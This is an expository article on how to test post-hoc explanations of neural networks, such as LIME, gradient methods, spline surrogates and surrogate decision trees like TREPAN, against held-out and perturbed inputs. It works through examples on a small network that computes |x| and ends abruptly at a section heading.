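# Testing explanations of neural networks on held-out and interpolated inputs

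## What a post-hoc explanation claims and how it can be tested

A post-hoc explanation is a simple description of a machine-learning model, written after the model has been trained. Such explanations are needed mostly for neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of small arithmetic units. The numbers that govern these units, called weights, can run into the billions, and a doctor can't learn from reading them why the network rated one patient as high-risk. A post-hoc explanation describes the network in a shorter form, such as a formula with a few terms or a small tree of yes-or-no questions. This description may not be true of the network. One way to check is to use it to predict the network's outputs on inputs that had no role in producing the description, and then compare the predictions with the actual outputs.

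A wrong explanation can cause harm. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who relies on an explanation to decide whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. They also note that US creditors must tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons, and that researchers have proposed explanation methods for generating these notices when the decision comes from a black-box model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

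### The network as a function

Most people who test explanations this way ignore the inside of the network and treat it as a function f. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, writes it as f: ℝⁿ → ℝ, a rule that takes a list of n numbers and returns one number. The list might hold a person's age, weight and smoking status, and the number might be a predicted insurance bill. The tester can only submit any input x and read off f(x). This discards information, but it lets the same test work on any model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, point out that testers often have no choice, because many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns predictions.

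Two properties of f matter for testing. First, f is fixed after training, so the same input ordinarily gives the same output. Second, f has a value at every input, including inputs that don't describe any real patient.

### Global explanations, local explanations and surrogates

Some models need no separate explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of a small decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a sequence of questions. A person can read the whole tree, which gives a global explanation that covers every prediction the model makes. A large tree is too much to take in at once, but a person can still follow a single input's path through it, which gives a local explanation of that prediction. A neural network normally allows neither, so it needs a separate explanation.

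A global explanation of a network describes f over the whole range of inputs of interest, while a local explanation covers one input, x0, and perhaps its surroundings. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, prefer global explanations because a data scientist with only local ones has to validate each prediction separately.

Both kinds often take the form of a surrogate, a simpler model g, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, fitted to the network's outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how local surrogates are usually built. The method generates a set of inputs around x0 (the neighbourhood), often by changing some of x0's features, and runs the network on each. It then fits g to the network's outputs, optionally giving more weight to the inputs closest to x0. LIME, probably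 the best known of these methods, fits a linear formula and uses its coefficients as attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

A linear formula can't follow a complicated network everywhere, but it may do well in a small enough region. The size of that region affects the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a network on a toy problem with two features and fitted linear surrogates around one input, each on 2,000 points from a disc of a different radius. The coefficient of one feature was positive on the widest disc but negative on the smaller discs, where the surrogates agreed better with the network. So even with no mistakes, changing the radius reversed the direction of the feature's estimated effect on the same prediction.

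The same group (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compared six local methods in a companion paper, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. All six are meant to explain a prediction, but they query the network at very different points around the same input. They argue that the choice of these points determines what the explanation means.

A local explanation is therefore a claim that the network's output behaves like g within a certain region. Dasgupta and colleagues note that methods of this kind sometimes leave the region unspecified, which makes it unclear whether the explanation applies to any other input. The claim can also be ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed a varied set of published tests and found that each checks whether the model's behaviour fits the claim the tester attributes to the explanation. They also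 proved that three existing tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A tester usually has the network's outputs, the surrogate's outputs and the true labels (the correct answers, such as people's actual bills), and can easily compare the wrong two.

For numerical outputs the usual yardstick is R², the share of the variance in a target that a set of predictions reproduces:

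R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between prediction and target) / (variance of the target)

A perfect match has an R² of 1. Predicting the target's mean every time gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. In an example from Eshbaugh, the labels followed the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, with a little noise. A network matched the labels with an R² of 0.98, but the best straight-line fit to the network's outputs had an R² of −0.01 against those outputs.

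Everything depends on which target goes into the formula. Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it:

| Quantity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | f(x) against the true labels | R² = 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the surrogate | g(x) against the true labels | R² = 0.67 |
| Fidelity of the surrogate | g(x) against f(x) | R² = 0.92 |
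| Faithfulness of the explanation | the explanation against the way the network arrives at f(x) | no score |

The surrogate scored 0.67 on the labels, while an ordinary linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the labels scored 0.78. So the surrogate predicted costs worse than the linear model, even though it copied the network closely. This is possible because the surrogate's error in copying the network can add to the network's own error. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the labels do, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 to a network with an accuracy of 0.87 could score as low as about 0.59 on the labels.

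An explanation can also match a network much more closely than the network matches the true values. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a network that predicted the fuel economy of cars. The network's mean squared error against the true values was 13.77, while the tree's error against the network was 2.37. Raising fidelity can even lower accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) studies "student" networks that learn to imitate a "teacher" network. Adding artificial images to the students' training data raised their fidelity, but in one of two settings it lowered their accuracy on the test labels.

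Tests of fidelity or faithfulness should not use true labels, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, an explanation has to work as well for a model's wrong predictions as for its right ones. Liu and Yang applied this principle to surrogates of 32 models. They trained eight models of several kinds, including neural networks, to predict stroke patients' outcomes, then made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw in each, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup of patients. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a surrogate for each model by querying it. A good surrogate for a flawed copy has to reproduce the flaw, however much that worsens its predictions of patients' outcomes. The surrogates' mean R² against the models' outputs was 0.976 overall and 0.941 for the neural networks alone.

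The table gives no number for faithfulness because faithfulness concerns how the network reaches its output, which comparing outputs doesn't measure directly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process, but they report that the field has no standard answer to what a reasoning process is or how to compare two of them.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Liu and Yang call their R² "faithfulness", and Shanklin and colleagues note that the literature uses "fidelity" as a synonym for it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's true reasoning, which is close to the reverse of the definitions in the table. For surrogates, the review counts 34 publications that bear on what it calls output faithfulness and only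 3 on internal faithfulness. Most of the effort has gone into comparing outputs, presumably because researchers know how to do that.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe the network, not the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model with a faithful explanation still doesn't show that the phenomenon works the way the model does. Scientists who draw discoveries from a trained network need outside evidence that the phenomenon works the same way.

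### Held-out inputs when the network supplies the labels

A model's score on the data used to fit it doesn't show how well it will do on new inputs. A lookup table that stores every training input with its label would get a perfect score on those inputs and be useless on any other. Machine-learning researchers therefore use a held-out split, fitting the model on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Surrogates need a held-out split for the same reason, since a big enough decision tree can match the network on every input used to grow it and be badly wrong on inputs between them.

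The target for a surrogate g is the network's output f(x) instead of the label. Bastani and colleagues take an ordinary test set and replace each label with f(x). An input is held-out if nobody used it to build g, even if the network trained on it.

Labels are easy to get when the target is the model's prediction. Researchers must wait six months for a stroke patient's six-month outcome, but the model produces its prediction immediately. Liu and Yang knew the outcomes of 7,578 of their 7,686 test patients but could score their surrogates on all of them. The inputs can also be synthetic. Bastani and colleagues estimate the distribution of the training inputs, sample new inputs from it and label them with the model, which gives their decision tree more training data and reduces overfitting. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores local surrogates on 50,000 synthetic points near the explained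 input.

The labels are also free of noise, because a fixed model gives identical records identical outputs. Any difference between g and f is therefore the surrogate's own error. Patient outcomes, in contrast, are noisy. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so no model can predict outcomes perfectly. Liu and Yang's stroke models ranked patients with a C statistic of about 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

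Unlimited queries give the tester no reason to choose one set of test inputs over another. Recorded data more or less fixes this choice, but with synthetic data the tester has to make it, and the score can depend heavily on it. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine an explanation of an animal recogniser that leaves out marsupials, which might be fine in North America but not in Australia. Eshbaugh measured a similar effect with California house prices. In the middle 80 percent of areas by income, a linear surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65. It fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth and was about 0.65 again in the richest tenth, although there the surrogate predicted the actual prices better than the network did.

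A fidelity score means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. One option is to test the explanation on weighted averages of the known inputs, to see whether it also holds between them.

### A network that computes |x|

A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. It has one input x and two hidden units of the type that Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, call rectifier units. Such a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The usual name for this operation is ReLU, with ReLU(s) = max(0, s). One hidden unit has weight 1, the other has weight −1, both constants are zero, and the output layer adds the two together:

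f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

For x = 2 the units give 2 and 0, and for x = −2 they give 0 and 2, so the output is 2 both times.

Let the explained input be x0 = 1. A natural local explanation is g(x) = x, which means that the output rises one for one with x. This is exact for every positive x and wrong for every negative x. At x = −2, g gives −2 but the network gives 2. g also gets the direction wrong there, because the network's output falls as x rises when x is negative.

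Larger networks of this type have the same structure with many more pieces. Chu, Hu and colleagues proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) that a classifier network with such units is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each exact on its own region of the input space. The network for |x| has two regions, which meet at zero. The sentence "the output rises one for one with x" does not specify where they meet.

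### From a good score to a belief

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. That seems right, and it means that failed predictions count against an explanation. It is harder to justify the reverse inference, from successful predictions to a faithful explanation. Bastani and colleagues make this inference when they write that a surrogate which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of reasoning to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides evidence against relying on that assumption. It examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that agreement in predictions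 did not imply agreement in attributions.

Suppose a surrogate scores 0.95 on thousands of held-out inputs. What can we conclude from that score about the explanation?

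## Local linear surrogates

That depends partly on how the surrogate was built. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants that researchers have developed since.

### LIME step by step

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as an example. A deep decision tree gave it a 0.99 probability of being spam. LIME treats every model as a black box, so the steps would be the same for a neural network.

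1. Describe the input with interpretable features. A network may represent words as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME uses a separate description x′ made of zeros and ones. For text, each entry records whether a word is present. For images, it records whether a patch of similar pixels, called a super-pixel, is visible or greyed out. The comment has seven words, counting the smiley, so its x′ is seven ones.
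2. Draw perturbations. LIME switches random entries of x′ to zero, which gives a new description z′, and converts z′ back into an ordinary input z. Switching off "For" and "channel!" gives "Christmas Song visit my ;)".
3. Query the model on each z. For the shortened comment, f(z) is 0.17.
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to x0, with π(z) = exp(−D(x0, z)² / σ²). D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at x0 and falls towards 0 with distance, faster when σ is small.
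5. Fit a linear formula g(z′) to the weighted samples. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. They then fit the K coefficients by weighted least squares.
6. Read off the coefficients as attributions.

Molnar prints five of the perturbed comments. The two that keep "channel!" score 0.99, and the three without it score 0.17. With K = 1, a surrogate that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 when "channel!" is present fits all five exactly, so the word gets an attribution of 0.82.

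In symbols, LIME solves this problem:

explanation(x0) = argmin over g ∈ G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

G is the set of surrogates that the user is willing to read, such as all linear formulas, and "argmin" picks the g that makes the sum smallest. L measures how badly g imitates the model f near x0, and the weights π define "near". Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For a tree it could be the depth. In the linear version,

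L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the perturbations, and Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. The model receives z but the surrogate receives z′, so g can express only what the interpretable features can. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". No amount of greying out patches will reveal that rule.

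The official software differs from the paper in ways that affect the explanation. According to the LIME library's documentation, the version for tabular data draws 5,000 samples by default. It centres the numerical features on the mean of the training data unless the user changes a setting to centre them on x0. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME's samples as centred on x0, which is true only with that setting. Molnar calls the default centring problematic, although it increases the chance that some samples get a different prediction from x0. The library also fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to L and so shrinks them all towards zero.

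### A fit by hand

To keep the arithmetic short, let the network be f(x) = |x|, a small one, with x0 = 1 and σ = 1, and suppose the sampler draws five inputs. Because the input has a single numerical feature, z′ can equal z.

| Sample x | Output f(x) | Squared distance from x0 | Weight π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 |

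The samples lie symmetrically around x0, so the formula for the weighted least-squares slope is simple:

slope = Σ π(x)(x − 1)f(x) / Σ π(x)(x − 1)² = 0.809 / 0.882 ≈ 0.92

The fitted value at x0 is 1.02, so the surrogate is g(x) = 1.02 + 0.92(x − 1), and the attribution for x is 0.92. The network's real slope at x0 is 1. The surrogate's slope is lower because the sample at −1 lies on the other side of the bend at zero. With a very large σ, all five samples would count equally, and the slope would drop to 0.6.

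### Eight methods, one definition

Several methods that look unrelated to LIME do the same kind of fit. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, call it local function approximation. The user picks a distribution Z of random noise ε, combines the noise with x0 to get perturbed inputs, and looks for the surrogate with the lowest average loss:

g* = argmin over g ∈ G of E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ε)], with ε drawn from Z

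E is the average over the noise, and ℓ is the loss on one perturbed input. Han and colleagues require the average loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbed input. They proved that eight popular methods fit this definition with a linear g and differ only in their neighbourhood and loss.

In the table below, ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so a zero in ε deletes a feature. The exponential kernel is LIME's π. The Shapley kernel, which comes from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, gives the most weight to inputs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features.

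| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x0 + ε, ε normal with standard deviation σ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x0 + ε, ε normal with standard deviation σ | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as σ → 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | εx0, ε uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradients × Input | εx0, ε uniform between a and 1, as a → 1 | Gradient matching |
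| LIME | x0 ⊙ ε, ε zeros and ones, exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x0 ⊙ ε, ε zeros and ones, Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x0 ⊙ ε, ε has a single one in a random place | Squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of the network and the surrogate, while gradient matching compares their gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. The proof for SmoothGrad starts from its loss, the average of ‖∇f(x0 + ε) − w‖², where ∇f is the network's gradient, ε is the noise added to x0, and w holds the surrogate's coefficients. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so the best w is the network's average gradient around x0, which is what SmoothGrad computes. C-LIME uses only outputs, but with enough samples it converges to the same coefficients. For |x| with x0 = 1 and σ = 1, both methods' coefficients approach 0.68, because about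 84 percent of the noisy inputs have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of −1.

Han and colleagues also checked the correspondence on a network that predicts life expectancy. They explained 100 predictions twice with each method, once using a standard software library and once using their own definition. For each method, the two sets of explanations were very similar.

The framework helps explain why methods give different explanations of the same prediction. For the network for |x| at x0 = −2, Vanilla Gradients gives the slope, −1. Occlusion compares f(−2) = 2 with f(0) = 0 and gives +2. Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input also give +2, as does LIME if "off" means setting x to zero. The signs differ because −1 describes the effect of a small change in x, while +2 describes the effect of having x at −2 instead of at zero. Han and colleagues found the same division for linear models.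 The three methods that add noise recover the model's coefficients, and the other five recover each coefficient multiplied by the input's value. They also proved that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood unless the surrogate can match the model everywhere.

Samples that only switch features on and off can miss how a function behaves in between, as Han and colleagues show with sine waves. For f(x) = sin(πx) and x0 = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is on (x = 1) or off (x = 0), so a surrogate that always outputs zero has no error on any such sample, including held-out ones. But at x = 0.5, the function's output is 1.

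All eight methods in the table depend only on the function f, so they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different arithmetic. For example, a network that computes 2·ReLU(x) − x has the same output as the network for |x| at every input.

### Scoring a surrogate on its own samples

A surrogate is a trained model, so Han and colleagues recommend splitting the perturbations into training, validation and test sets. They knew of no LIME implementation that did this, so a surrogate could overfit a small number of perturbations. The gap dates from the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the samples they use to fit it.

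For example, if the sampler drew only 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the |x| network, the fit would be g(x) = x, with an R² of 1 on those samples. A fresh sample at −1 would expose the error, because g(−1) = −1 while the network outputs 1.

The number of features also affects R². Ordinary least squares with p features and n samples gets an average R² of about p/(n − 1) even when the outputs have no relation to the features. This is a harmless 0.002 for 10 features and 5,000 samples, but 0.25 for 50 features and 200 samples. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 samples per explanation. Very uneven weights make the problem worse because the heavily weighted samples largely determine the fit.

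ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME for text, is one exception to Han and colleagues' remark. Its source code sets aside 30 percent of the perturbations and scores the surrogate on them. However, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) still reports LIME's fidelity as the R² on the neighbourhood samples, averaged over all the explained inputs, which doesn't correct the optimism in each score.

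Holding out some perturbations, as ELI5 does, detects overfitting. But the held-out perturbations come from the same sampler as the training ones, so a surrogate can score well even if the neighbourhood is badly chosen.

### Kernel width

For LIME, choosing the neighbourhood mostly means choosing σ. Molnar considers this choice the method's biggest problem and knows of no good way to make it. Changing σ can reverse the direction of a feature's estimated effect, as changing the radius did for Poyiadzi and colleagues.

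The library's default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* argues that this is too wide to count as local, since it exceeds 1 with two or more columns. But there is a reason for a wide default. If the columns are independent and each has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random rows is about twice the number of columns. With 13 columns and the default width of 2.7, a sample at that distance gets a weight of about 0.03, compared with about 5 trillionths at a width of 1.

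So a user who wants a more local explanation can't simply lower σ. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) tried this on a wine classifier in *S-LIME*, and at σ = 0.1 LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. LIME draws its samples without regard to σ and weights them afterwards, so with a small σ almost all the weight fell on x0 itself, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point.

Ridge regression makes the failure worse, as the fit by hand shows. With σ = 0.5, the samples at 0 and 2 get weights of only 0.018, and those at −1 and 3 get practically nothing. Without a penalty the slope is still 1.00, since 0.037 / 0.037 is 1. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 adds 1 to the denominator:

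slope = 0.037 / (0.037 + 1) ≈ 0.035

The attribution is now close to zero, even though the network hasn't changed. More samples would help, because they add to both sums while λ stays the same. Drawing each of the five inputs 1,000 times would bring the slope back to 0.97.

With many features, this remedy becomes impractical. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives the example of an image with 20 super-pixels, where LIME uses a kernel width of 0.25 and shows or hides each super-pixel with equal probability. A sample that hides half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample that hides one gets about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 samples in 100,000 hide one or none. In their tests on photographs, LIME's R² was close to zero at this width. The explanations also changed from run to run. With more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between the top 20 super-pixels of two runs was about 0.4, where 1 means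 identical sets.

These weights assume Euclidean distance. The LIME documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images, which would give a half-hidden image a weight of about 0.25. The collapse therefore depends on the settings, so users have to check for it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics* uses ridge regression with a width of 0.1, which may cause problems depending on how spread out its samples are and how strong its penalty is.

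*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) seems to report the opposite of what Gaudel and colleagues found. In its experiment, a narrower kernel raised R² but made the explanations less stable. However, the toy data had only one feature, so plenty of samples fell close to x0. A network is probably easier to imitate in a smaller region around x0, provided that the sampler puts enough points there.

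Even a well-supported fit can be misread. Garreau and von Luxburg (*Explaining the Explainer*, 2020) proved that, under certain assumptions, LIME's coefficients for tabular data are roughly proportional to the model's slopes, but the constants of proportionality depend on settings such as the kernel width. In one of their experiments, two features had slopes of the same size but one got a much larger coefficient, so ranking the features by coefficient would have misled a reader.

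### Drawing the samples near x0

The obvious fix is to make σ control where the samples fall. Tan and colleagues do this for on/off features by dropping the weights and keeping each super-pixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This converges to the same explanation as LIME and needs far fewer samples. It can't make the features more local, though, because the smallest possible change still removes a whole super-pixel. At σ = 0.25, the formula hides a given super-pixel about once in nine million draws, so nearly every sample would be the original photograph.

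Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME, which lets the features vary continuously. For images, it draws each feature uniformly between 1 − σ and 1 and blends the super-pixel with black accordingly, so a value of 0.9 gives 90 percent of the original brightness. For tables, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to x0. It weights all samples equally. If the model is smooth at x0 and the user doesn't limit the number of features, the coefficients approach the gradient as σ shrinks. The explanation therefore has a definite meaning at the small widths where LIME fails.

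For a network with one hidden layer, S-LIME reached an average R² of 0.97 on a diabetes dataset, against 0.72 for LIME. On Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, it scored 0.79 against 0.31. For a larger network that classifies handwritten digits, the two methods were about equal, at 0.56 and 0.57. These comparisons are probably biased towards S-LIME, because Gaudel and colleagues chose σ for each method to maximise R², and S-LIME can shrink its neighbourhood until almost any smooth function is nearly linear within it.

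The evidence from models with known important features doesn't have this weakness. For a logistic regression on Compas, S-LIME found all of the important features on average, while LIME found 52 percent. On a dataset of star brightness over time, the explanations overlapped most with the important segments at the widths where R² was highest. This supports fidelity scores, at least for models simple enough that the important features are known. For a deep network, the best σ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three inputs.

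S-LIME can't handle text, because a word can't be partly removed. It also fails on decision trees and random forests. Their outputs are flat except for sudden jumps, so with a small σ S-LIME finds a slope of zero for every feature, which is correct but uninformative.

### Letting the surrogate bend

Better sampling leaves the surrogate straight, and a straight line can't follow |x| across zero. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, change both the samples and the surrogate. They take their samples from a ball around x0, using a technique called N-ball sampling:

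1. Draw n random numbers from a normal distribution, one per feature, and divide the list by its length. This gives a random direction s.
2. Draw a radius r. Its probability density is proportional to K(r)·rⁿ⁻¹, where K is the distance kernel and the second factor allows for the greater room in the outer layers of the ball.
3. Query the network at z = x0 + r·s.

For a Gaussian kernel, the ball extends to a radius that contains at least 99 percent of the distribution. With two features and σ = 0.5, that radius is about 1.5. This is nearly the same as the normal noise S-LIME uses for tabular data, but without the most distant samples.

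The surrogate is a regression spline, of a type called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). Its building blocks are pairs of hinge functions, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), each of which is zero on one side of a knot t and rises in a straight line on the other. The method takes its candidate knots from the sampled values of each feature, and builds up a weighted sum step by step:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁h₁(z) + … + β_Q h_Q(z)

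Each h is a hinge or a product of hinges, and the products let the surrogate represent interactions between features. The user sets the maximum number of terms, Q. A hinge is the same function as a ReLU unit, so this surrogate suits ReLU networks. For |x|, two hinges with a knot at zero and coefficients of 1 reproduce the network exactly on both sides.

Shrestha and colleagues consider splines about as interpretable as linear regression, but turning a spline into attributions is harder. They treat each coefficient as the contribution of its hinge, then combine the contributions that involve the same feature. For |x| at x0 = 1, adding the coefficients of the two hinges would give x an attribution of 2. But the network's slope there is 1, and the second hinge contributes nothing because it is zero at that point. A fidelity test would miss this mistake because it scores only the surrogate's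 outputs, which match the network's exactly, and not the attribution that the user reads.

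## Tree-based explainers

Tree-based explainers fit a decision tree to the network's outputs, either across the whole range of inputs or only near x0. The tree can approximate nonlinear behavior, and readers can take the explanation directly from its splits instead of combining coefficients.

### Growing a tree on the network's outputs

When the network returns a number, such as a price or a probability, the surrogate is usually a regression tree. The standard procedure for fitting one, CART (classification and regression trees), takes a set of inputs and the network's output on each.

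1. Start with all the inputs in one group and predict the group's mean output for every member.
2. Consider every question of the form "is feature j at most t?" Each question divides the group in two. Choose the one that most reduces the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the mean of their own group.
3. Repeat this within each new group.
4. Stop at a depth limit, which caps the number of questions between the top of the tree (the root) and a final group (a leaf).

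For a new input, the tree predicts the mean output of the leaf that the input reaches.

Take the network for |x| again, with the five samples from the linear fit: −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The outputs are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their squared error around the mean of 1.4 is 5.2. With thresholds halfway between neighbouring samples, there are four possible questions:

| Question | Outputs if yes | Outputs if no | Remaining squared error |
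|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −0.5 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5.00 |
| x ≤ 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.50 |
| x ≤ 1.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 1.17 |
| x ≤ 2.5 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 2.00 |

The best question is x ≤ 1.5. With a depth limit of 1, the tree stops there and predicts 0.67 at x0 = 1, where the network outputs 1. With a limit of 2, the tree splits the group on the left again, and the thresholds −0.5 and 0.5 reduce its error equally. Splitting at −0.5 puts x0 in a leaf with the sample at 0, so the tree predicts 0.5 at x0. If the threshold is 0.5, x0 has its own leaf and the prediction is 1. LIME's weights would break the tie in favour of the threshold 0.5, because they increase the error from mixing the samples at 0 and 1. Without weights, a slight change in the samples could decide which explanation the user gets.

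Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, write the finished tree as a sum over its leaves:

g(x) = Σ c_j · 1{x ∈ R_j}

R_j is the box-shaped region that leads to leaf j, c_j is the leaf's mean output, and 1{x ∈ R_j} is 1 if x lies in that region and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is therefore constant within each region and can jump at the boundaries, so it needs many leaves to follow a slope. Its predictions also stay within the range of the outputs in its sample. This helps with probabilities, since a linear surrogate can return a "probability" of 1.2, but it also means this tree can't predict more than 3 for |x| at x = 10.

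The procedure is greedy, because it evaluates each question only by its immediate effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two words is present, and 0 otherwise. On the four possible combinations, a question about either word alone leaves the error unchanged, although asking about both would remove it. A program that requires an improvement at every step would stop at the root.

### From paths to rules and counterfactuals

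If the network returns a decision instead of a number, the surrogate can be a classification tree. Its questions aim to separate the decisions, and each leaf predicts its most common one. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, illustrate how to read such a tree with a loan applicant who is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The tree's answer is "deny". The explanation is the list of conditions on the applicant's path from root to leaf:

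if age ≤ 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny

The method uses other leaves to find counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would reverse the decision. Four leaves in this tree grant the loan, and for each one the method counts the conditions on its path that the applicant fails.

| Path to a leaf that grants the loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, clerk, income > 900 | 1 |
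| 17 < age ≤ 25, other job | 1 |
| age > 25, other job, income ≤ 1,500 | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | 2 |

The explainer keeps the paths with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails, so the applicant learns that an income above 900 or a different kind of job would have been enough. This count doesn't measure how large the changes are or whether they are feasible, and Guidotti and colleagues point out that people cannot lower their age.

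Both the rule and the counterfactuals describe the tree, so the network might still refuse the same applicant with an income of 901. A single query to the network would check this, and Guidotti and colleagues include that check in their evaluation. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over such trees, also measures the reliability of each leaf in the surrogate tree. It treats the leaf's confidence as its fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction there.

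### One tree for the whole network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which extracts a single classification tree from a network. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) credits them with the first algorithm of this kind.

TREPAN addresses a weakness of ordinary tree-growing, which is that every question divides the data and leaves less for the questions below it. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients. Three levels down, a tree has up to eight groups, with fewer than 40 patients each on average. But a network will label as many inputs as the user wants, so TREPAN generates more:

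1. It replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's own predictions.
2. At each node (a point where the tree may ask a question), it lists the answers that lead there, such as "age above 50". It then draws random inputs that satisfy these constraints and asks the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated together, for each question.
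3. It chooses the question that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to improve on this with an "m-of-n" question, which is true when at least m of n conditions hold. An example is "at least two of these three symptoms".
4. It makes a node a leaf if further queries show that, with high probability, nearly all inputs there get the same class. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in their experiments.

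TREPAN doesn't work through the tree level by level. It next expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A node that gets 10 percent of the inputs and is right on half of them scores 0.05. It goes ahead of a node that gets 40 percent and is right on nine in ten, which scores 0.04. A small tree therefore spends its questions where they can correct the most disagreement.

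TREPAN generates inputs using a separately estimated distribution for each feature, so it ignores correlations between features apart from the constraints on the path through the tree. It can therefore generate impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, and then fit the tree to the network's outputs for them. However, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, and the trees agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 percent of them.

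TREPAN does not depend on the network's architecture, and later researchers kept its use of queries. The survey describes a variant that grows CART trees from TREPAN's samples. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies a related algorithm to language models and calculates how many samples the algorithm needs for a guarantee.

### A tree in LIME's place

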